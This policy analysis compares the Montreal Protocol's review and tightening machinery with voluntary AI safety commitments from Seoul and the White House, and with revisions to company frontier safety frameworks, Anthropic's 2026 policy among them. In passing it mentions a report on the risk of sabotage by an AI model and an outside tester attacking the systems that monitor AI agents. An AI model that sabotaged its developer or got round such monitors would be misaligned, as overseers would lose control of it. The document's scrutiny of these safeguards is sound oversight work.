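The Parties need data to check whether anyone is keeping to the limits. Under the rules as amended in London, each Party must report its annual production, imports and exports of every controlled chemical within nine months of the year's end. It must also report how much it destroyed and how much it used as feedstock, meaning raw material for making other chemicals. Because the Parties meet annually, a problem in one year's data can reach ministers fairly soon.

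The Parties adopted a first version of the non-compliance procedure in London in 1990, and the Bulletin dates the established procedure to Copenhagen in 1992. Under the 1990 text, a Party could raise a concern about another Party, which then had a chance to reply. The case went to an Implementation Committee, which at first consisted of five Parties elected by the rest. The committee looked for "an amicable resolution" and reported to the annual meeting, which could call for steps to bring the Party back into compliance, including assistance. The Secretariat could also pass information to the committee, so a case did not depend on one government's willingness to accuse another.

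The Parties have rarely gone much further than help and persuasion. In November 2025 they suspended a Party's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) with other Parties. HCFCs, which are replacements for CFCs, still damage ozone, but less than CFCs do.

The procedure depends on ordinary diplomacy. At the same meeting, a dispute over which country should represent the Eastern European group left the Implementation Committee's membership unsettled, and the Parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to complete it.

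### From Copenhagen to Kigali

After 1992 most of the changes concerned other chemicals. The Copenhagen Amendment had added controls on HCFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide. The Parties had capped each developed country's use of HCFCs at its 1989 level plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 use of CFCs. At Vienna in 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the 3.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. A country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989 thus lost 300 tonnes of its HCFC allowance. The change took effect for all Parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

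In Montreal in 1997, the Parties again tightened several schedules and adopted an amendment that introduced licences for imports and exports. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 brought bromochloromethane under control and added further controls on HCFCs. It entered into force in 2002 (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2003). In 2007 the Parties used an adjustment to bring the HCFC phase-out in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030, leaving a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

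By then the treaty was helping to create a different problem. Firms were replacing CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. Governments negotiated for seven years before adding HFCs to the Protocol. Because the Protocol exists to protect the ozone layer, they also needed a legal reason to include gases that do not damage it. They found one in the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose definition of harmful effects includes changes in climate. That wording imposed no limits itself, but it helped governments to set limits on HFCs in 2016.

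Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent from their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent, and a second group, which starts later, has until 2047 to cut them by 85 per cent. The Secretariat reports that almost all Parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

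### What the procedure did not do by itself

The Kigali Amendment entered into force in 2019, but it binds only the states that ratify it, whereas an adjustment would have bound every Party within months. Of the 198 Parties, 169 had ratified it by November 2025 and 176 a year later, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 that had not done so ten years after its adoption include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria and Kazakhstan. That is a good record for an environmental treaty, though the four earlier amendments eventually reached 197 ratifications each.

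A chemical is added to the Protocol's controls only if a government is willing to push for it. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho asked the expert panels for more information on nitrous oxide, arguing that it is the last ozone-depleting substance the Protocol does not control. Lesotho withdrew the proposal during the meeting but left open the possibility of raising it again.

Annual reports can also miss emissions. In 2018 scientists taking independent atmospheric measurements announced that emissions of CFC-11, one of the five main CFCs, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The Parties' own data could not have revealed the problem, because a government can report only the production it knows about and is willing to admit.

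A similar gap remains for HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) gives a difference of 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes between reported emissions and those that scientists infer from the atmosphere. At the warming potential du Toit gives for the gas, that is equivalent to roughly 120 to 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The expert panels found no new industry or source that could explain the gap. A year later, in Kigali, the Parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily.

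The Parties have also put off some work that might close such gaps. In November 2025 they postponed decisions on feedstocks, on strengthening the Protocol's institutions and on reorganising the technology and economics panel. At the November 2026 meeting, the Ozone Secretariat reports, they dealt with the panel's organisation but could not agree on new atmospheric monitoring stations. Talks on institutions, including licensing, data reporting and illegal trade, will continue in 2027. The Parties can still reach agreement, and they adopted 22 decisions at the 2026 meeting, but they have more difficulty detecting and stopping violations than setting schedules.

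### How the Protocol does on the three tests

The Protocol easily passes the test of scheduled review. The Parties must assess the controls at least every four years and can choose to do so sooner, as they did in London when they set a review for 1992. Annual data show whether each country has met its own target, which the Paris Agreement's collective stocktake cannot show. The HFC-23 gap is a weakness in the checking, although atmospheric measurements did reveal the gap.

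The treaty also sets out how a review can lead to stricter terms. For chemicals already on the list, the Parties can respond to an assessment by adopting a binding schedule at their next annual meeting, provided someone has circulated the proposal six months ahead. Adding new chemicals is slower, and a government can avoid being bound by not ratifying the change. In both cases the Parties have to want the change, since under the text they only "may decide" on adjustments.

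The legal text is weakest at preventing backsliding. Article 2(9) does not require adjustments to be stricter, and the Parties loosened one limit in London. A Party may also withdraw on a year's notice after four years under the controls. But a schedule stays in force unless the Parties agree to change it. To weaken it against opposition, a government would need two-thirds of the votes and majorities among both developing and developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, a government can weaken its own pledge without anyone else's consent.

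Besides the voting rule, restrictions on trade with non-members, payments to developing countries and the arrival of substitutes helped hold the terms in place, because they made it expensive or pointless to go back. With these, the Protocol also passes the third test and qualifies as a ratchet.

### The years before 1987

The Protocol's first controls were modest but specific enough to tighten later. In 1987 each developed country that joined accepted a numerical limit, a date and a duty to report its figures. When the Parties met in London, they revised numbers that already applied to all of them.

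The AI summit declarations contain nothing comparable for governments to adjust. A summit can publish a stricter declaration, but it will be no more binding than the old one, and a government that dislikes it can decline to sign. Such declarations are closer to the 1977 World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which emphasized shared research. Even the Vienna Convention went further in law, because it required its Parties to keep reviewing its implementation. It also set out how they could adopt a protocol.

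The research and meetings before 1987 led to a binding treaty, which governments signed while the science was still uncertain. If the AI summits are at a similar stage, their lack of binding terms after three years is weak evidence that they will never produce any. But the ozone treaty's later adjustments are much better evidence of how a binding limit can become stricter than of how a voluntary promise becomes a binding limit. Governments made that change between 1985 and 1987 by negotiating a new agreement, and they had no adjustment procedure until then.

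## What companies promised in Seoul, and who delivered

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments would be easier to tighten later than the governments' declarations, because they gave the companies a task and a deadline. Each of the 16 firms that accepted them in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

The text archived by AGORA commits companies to three outcomes: managing the risks of their frontier models effectively (commitments I to V), being accountable for doing so (VI), and being appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII). The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but gave nobody the job of deciding whether a company had kept them. The table lists what would break each commitment and who could show it.

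| Commitment | What would break it | Who could show it |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Releasing a frontier model without assessing it | Staff, or outsiders if the company publishes its assessments |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check models against them | Having no thresholds, or not testing against them | Any reader of the framework for missing thresholds; staff or outside testers for missing tests |
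| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Giving no explanation | Any reader |
| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold, and halt if safeguards cannot keep risks below it | Having no stated process, or going ahead with a model that is over the limit | Any reader for a missing process; only someone with the test results for the rest |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Abandoning the work | Someone who can see budgets and staffing |
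| VI. Follow I to V, and assign roles and resources | Ignoring the framework, or leaving nobody responsible for it | Staff, or a reviewer with access to internal records |
| VII. Tell the public how implementation is going | Withholding information that is neither dangerous nor commercially sensitive | Any reader can notice a silence, but only the company knows whether the exception applies |
| VIII. Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess risks and adherence | Not explaining whether governments or others take part | Any reader |

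Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists and covers the right subjects, but to find out whether a company follows it, they would need test results, internal records or an employee willing to talk. Some of the commitments are also loosely worded. For example, companies promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company that skipped this step could say it had judged the assessment inappropriate.

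Commitment IV is the most demanding. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", a promise known as a pause commitment. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The clearest breach would be for a company to record that a model was over the threshold and develop or deploy it anyway. A company that set the threshold too high or tested carelessly would be much harder to accuse of a breach. Companies were meant to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but no government has to approve the thresholds.

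### Room to revise

The introduction to the Seoul commitments allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" as the science develops, provided they publish updates with their reasons. Commitment V requires them to monitor whether their safeguards are adequate, add more where needed, and take account of new standards and best practice. Commitment VI requires them to continuously review their internal governance.

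Commitment V could force a company to do more as its models become more dangerous, since old safeguards might no longer keep the risk below the threshold. But the company can also change the threshold. The provision for evolving approaches covers everything "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", including the promise to halt. A company could therefore argue that the Seoul terms let it drop that promise if it publishes its reasons. A critic could reply that only the approaches may change, and that the company must still manage its risks effectively. The question became practical in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026).

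The commitments do not require stricter terms later, set any date after the Paris summit or name a reviewer. They include no procedure for leaving, so a company could presumably withdraw by saying so, or just stop mentioning them. The UK government's page records only one change since publication, the addition of new signatories in February 2025.

Under the commitments, a company's thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which its home government is party. If governments ever agreed on stricter limits for frontier AI, companies would already have promised to follow them. The shared thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would be an obvious candidate, although a non-binding declaration might not count as an agreement.

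The flexibility was deliberate. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised their emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". This was reasonable, because methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024 and fixed rules might have become outdated. The ozone treaty also allowed for changing science, but its Parties had to revise their limits together, on a timetable, while each AI company can revise its own limits alone at any time.

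### Twenty signatories, twelve frameworks

The best record of which companies delivered comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped to invent safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, ten as part of the original sixteen and two, Magic and Nvidia, in February 2025. The other eight of the twenty signatories had no published framework.

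METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had published no framework and treats IBM and Samsung separately. Neither of these two seems to have delivered the promised framework "focused on severe risks". IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, without such a framework. Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance, but a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world.

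METR also recorded which elements each framework contains. Three of them closely match commitments II and IV: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The breakdown below groups the signatories by these elements as of December 2025.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
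| A framework lacking at least one of them | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Only six of the twenty companies had written down the main things they promised in Seoul. Cohere's framework had none of the three elements in METR's tally, while Amazon's and xAI's lacked only a condition for halting development. The tally is lenient because it records only whether an element is present, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

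Some of the missing companies have a partial excuse. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and a firm that makes none has little to put in a framework. This might cover IBM or Samsung, although both knew the definition when they signed. MiniMax and 01.ai joined only three days before the deadline, but they still hadn't published a framework ten months later. The excuse is weakest for Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which continue to release large general-purpose models. Mistral is a French company, and the deadline it missed was set for the summit in Paris. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an American campaigning non-profit's report card on nine leading developers, found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a framework by early June 2026.

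The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. METR's first study of frameworks, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR listed twelve companies with frameworks, although xAI's was still a draft. Some of the nine newcomers might have published anyway, but the European code of practice and the Californian law that now call for frameworks came later in 2025. In December, the list still had the same twelve companies. The commitments set no second deadline, so the remaining signatories had little reason to hurry once the first had passed.

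Counting documents somewhat overstates how well the companies did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen on how well they had fulfilled the promise by the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the same result as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. Meta and xAI were among the ten, though both appeared on METR's list the next month. These grades depend on the grader's judgement, but they show how much the success rate changes when the documents' contents are assessed.

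The commitments also don't cover some important developers. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI companies, as non-signatories. Both joined a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues explain that seventeen firms promised in that pledge to assess the safety of models before releasing them. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

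### The earlier promises to the White House

The Seoul commitments were not the first of their kind. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised to:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses;
- share information about risks;
- protect model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
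- help people to recognise AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- apply AI to major problems such as climate change.

The introduction to the Seoul text lists the same eight practices, which the companies affirm as current best practice. Seoul added the framework, with its thresholds and pause commitment, and a date for publishing it.

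*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, worded as closely as possible to the original. The team looked for answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

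The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper gives the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The gap matches an inconsistency over Palantir, which is listed among the firms scoring zero in the introduction but has full marks in the results table. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding reports of flaws, and red-teaming was barely higher. The highest, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because firms that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among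 the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84 per cent.

All sixteen companies had publicly described what their models can do, which also helps market them, but only five had reported the results of safety evaluations.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. A zero meant that the researchers had found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security details private. But the researchers were lenient about vague promises. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. They also could not tell what the companies would have done without the promises. They mainly criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the results. They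 recommended precise wording, promises tailored to each kind of company, and a public progress report, for example after six months.

Eight of the ten companies that signed both sets of promises have published a framework; IBM and Inflection have not. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published one, so largely the same firms did well on both sets. Their size and the public attention they attract may explain this better than the wording of either text does.

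### How much a published framework is worth

Published frameworks make companies easier to check than they were in 2023, when outsiders had to search through blog posts and technical papers for signs that companies were keeping their White House promises. Outsiders can now compare a company's framework with its behaviour and with its competitors' frameworks. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected in 2024 that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national regulation.

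But publishing a framework is the easiest of the promises to keep. A company can write one without delaying a product, and can choose wording it expects to be able to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that vague commitments in the twelve frameworks make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. There is also little evidence about what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute rates Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but bases this on the company's own answers to a survey.

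Companies have been slower to keep promises that require them to give something up. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

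*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the Seoul commitment might be the best possible short of every company adopting a specific policy. It also complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. On that view, a framework's value depends on whether anyone uses it to hold the company to account.

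### A disputed breach

British parliamentarians tried to do this in 2025, though they relied on the Seoul text rather than a company's framework. That March, Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" without a model card, the document in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

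In a background note, PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter, argued that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I by publishing its first safety report so late, and had explicitly violated commitment VIII. Google had not said whether governments took part in the testing, even when reporters asked. The company told Fortune that it was honouring its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

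The text of the commitments makes it hard to prove that Google was late. Commitment I requires a company to assess a model before deployment, but not to publish the assessment by then, and commitment VII sets no date for informing the public. PauseAI has a better case on commitment VIII, because Google's published reports had mentioned outside testers without naming them. Even there, a company can argue that the commitment sets no deadline, and Google named one of the testers in its reply to the letter. The parliamentarians in effect asked Google to fill the gaps in the text by counting a model as deployed once the public can use it, publishing safety reports on a fixed timetable, and naming every government agency and outside tester involved.

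Another dispute that year concerned which models the commitments cover. OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That could be a valid defence, since the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But again, only OpenAI had the authority to decide whether GPT-4.1 qualified.

### Reviews by outsiders

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes settling such questions through compliance reviews, in which a company hires an independent reviewer to check whether it is following its own framework. An adequacy review would assess whether the framework would keep the risks acceptably low even if the company followed it perfectly.

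They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, one of the big accounting firms would compare the framework with basic material such as policies and organisation charts. The company would announce that a review had taken place, without having to disclose the result, and would not delay anything because of it. The middle option adds staff interviews, an annual timetable and publication of the overall result. At the highest level, accountants and technical experts would turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and check each one every year against internal reports, interviews and the company's technical systems. The company would then publish a summary, and would hold back certain actions until it complied in key areas.

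Reviewers could find problems that managers had missed, and employees may tell an outsider things they have not told their bosses. A favourable review could also reassure competitors, which matters because some companies judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals release. The main drawbacks are cost, false reassurance, and security risks. In one case Homewood and colleagues cite, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. They think companies can limit this danger by vetting reviewers and logging which files they open.

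By the time of the paper, two of the twelve companies with frameworks, Anthropic and G42, had committed to such compliance reviews. OpenAI had promised something narrower, outside audits of its security controls. In 2026 METR examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including one on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. This is closer scrutiny than most developers have accepted, but it isn't a compliance review, which would check whether Anthropic had done everything its framework requires.

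Compliance reviews would make commitment VI much easier to check, but they would only measure a company against its own framework. A company with undemanding rules could pass every year, and one that expected to fail could change the rule before the review. Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, the first from September 2023 and the eighth from May 2026.

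## Whether company safety frameworks have become stricter or looser

A revision to a safety framework can change what the company promises to do about more dangerous future models, which safeguards protect its current models, and how much it tells the public. In a single revision in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, kept its existing safeguards, and committed to fuller public reports. Withdrawing the promise was backsliding, because the company had already accepted that obligation, while the commitment to fuller reports made the framework stricter. For a ratchet, the promises about future models matter most, because safeguards that suit today's models may not suit much more capable ones.

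### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria. These cover how a company finds risks, measures them and sets limits, which safeguards it plans, and who makes the decisions. SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and combined the results into a weighted average.

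Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. SaferAI also calculated that a composite company copying the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could make their frameworks much stricter without inventing anything. The easiest gains are in governance, because companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that other industries have long had. The composite scored 75 per cent on governance and the median company 20. In measuring risk and setting limits, even the composite scored only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods.

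The researchers acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

SaferAI scored the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company could act carefully and score badly because its framework was vague, or score well with an impressive framework it ignored. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and xAI's text of August 2025. They leave out Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and one set of scores cannot show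 a trend.

### Two frameworks that lost some of their detail

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was at work, so the researchers could compare the old and new texts. Both companies lost marks on several criteria.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | Outside experts would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
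| xAI: law enforcement | xAI would notify the authorities "immediately" | xAI "may notify" them |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold illustrated by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) | New tests and threat research will lead to updates | The company may update them if it finds this necessary after release |
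| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the draft's thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's assessment in December 2025 was more favourable. It credited xAI with formalising its framework and including quantitative thresholds, but noted that the framework did not specify which safeguards would follow if a model crossed one.

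Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most serious threats, but SaferAI thought the new definitions were less precise. SaferAI has the better case, at least on AI research. The previous definition referred to a doubling in the pace of progress, which an outsider could try to check, but only the company can decide what counts as "substantially" faster under the new one. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, also gave a figure for this risk, a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress.

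The researchers did not assume that companies changed their frameworks in bad faith. A company may simplify its public text while improving its internal procedures, or discover that an old threshold measured the wrong thing. They asked companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders could tell whether a change reflected something the company had learned or a weaker commitment. They mentioned Anthropic as a company that had explained its changes at length.

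### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other companies modelled theirs on it. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became more demanding as models became more capable. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 to its relevant models since May 2025. This level includes stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The table compares version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

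| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, with an exception if rivals were lax | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Protection against theft | ASL-3, then a higher standard meant to stop state-level thieves | ASL-3; the higher standard becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
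| Models that automate AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation that developers make such a case, once a model could double the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Summaries of evaluations | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
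| Rivals with better safeguards | No promise to match them | A "significant effort" to match them where the cost is similar or lower |

Anthropic's old pause promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explain that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct the widespread impression that its promise was binding.

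Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework reversed the default. The company used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were lax. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher if its rivals do, or if it is well ahead of them. The Montreal Protocol's drafters protected their cut in CFCs by making it take effect unless a large majority of Parties stopped it. Under Anthropic's new default, the company can avoid the most expensive safeguards by doing nothing.

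Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make the same case. Anthropic must then delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists, so these duties may rarely apply.

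Anthropic (2026) reported in its change log on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It still published a report on the danger of sabotage by that model, as it had promised when releasing an earlier model. But it no longer has to make the case that version 2.2 required for any model that crosses the old threshold.

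Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and the new policy commits it to keep ASL-3 or improve on it. But an earlier revision, version 2.2, narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop by excluding all sophisticated insiders instead of only those working for a state. Anthropic made that change in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3.

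Three more versions followed by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, without committing it to do so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This made the framework stricter, because managers no longer have the only say over who checks their work. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of the three versions restored the old promise to pause.

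### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason for the change was the disadvantage of acting alone. The old policy had committed Anthropic to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. But the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and the company argued that if it paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

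Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. It had also hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people.

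In 2023 Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. Instead, governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible without government help. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need assistance from national security agencies. The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

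Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Only some of these reasons support dropping the promise to pause. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or to act early when in doubt, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. The risk that a company pausing alone will fall behind does count against pausing, and it is the prisoners' dilemma that Downs thought soft agreements fail to solve. However, Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have meant falling behind.

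Anthropic also reports successes. Its staff built better filters because they had to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The rules therefore seem to have worked where Anthropic could afford the next safeguard and build it alone.

### GovAI's case for and against the change

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of version 3.0 but became more favourable as they studied it. Their biggest worry was that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have been a dramatic signal that the danger was real. Admitting to high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway will not have the same effect. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

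They also thought the company could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the release of any model above a certain capability. If only regulation can solve the problem of acting alone, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for it. The new reports rest largely on the company's own judgement. The policy requires outside review only when a model could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public report that readers cannot assess it.

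They defend the policy by arguing that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would leave it behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they think was the best choice. They particularly value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company regularly explains why it decided to go ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally.

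This argument is persuasive about honesty, but its list of choices is too short. Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as a pause of fixed length while it published its evidence and asked others to join. It could also have adopted the extra commitments that Williams and Freund themselves propose.

They also worried that competitors would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat cannot have started the trend, though, because five months earlier Google DeepMind had removed its own sentence about pausing.

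### Four companies and their pause pledges

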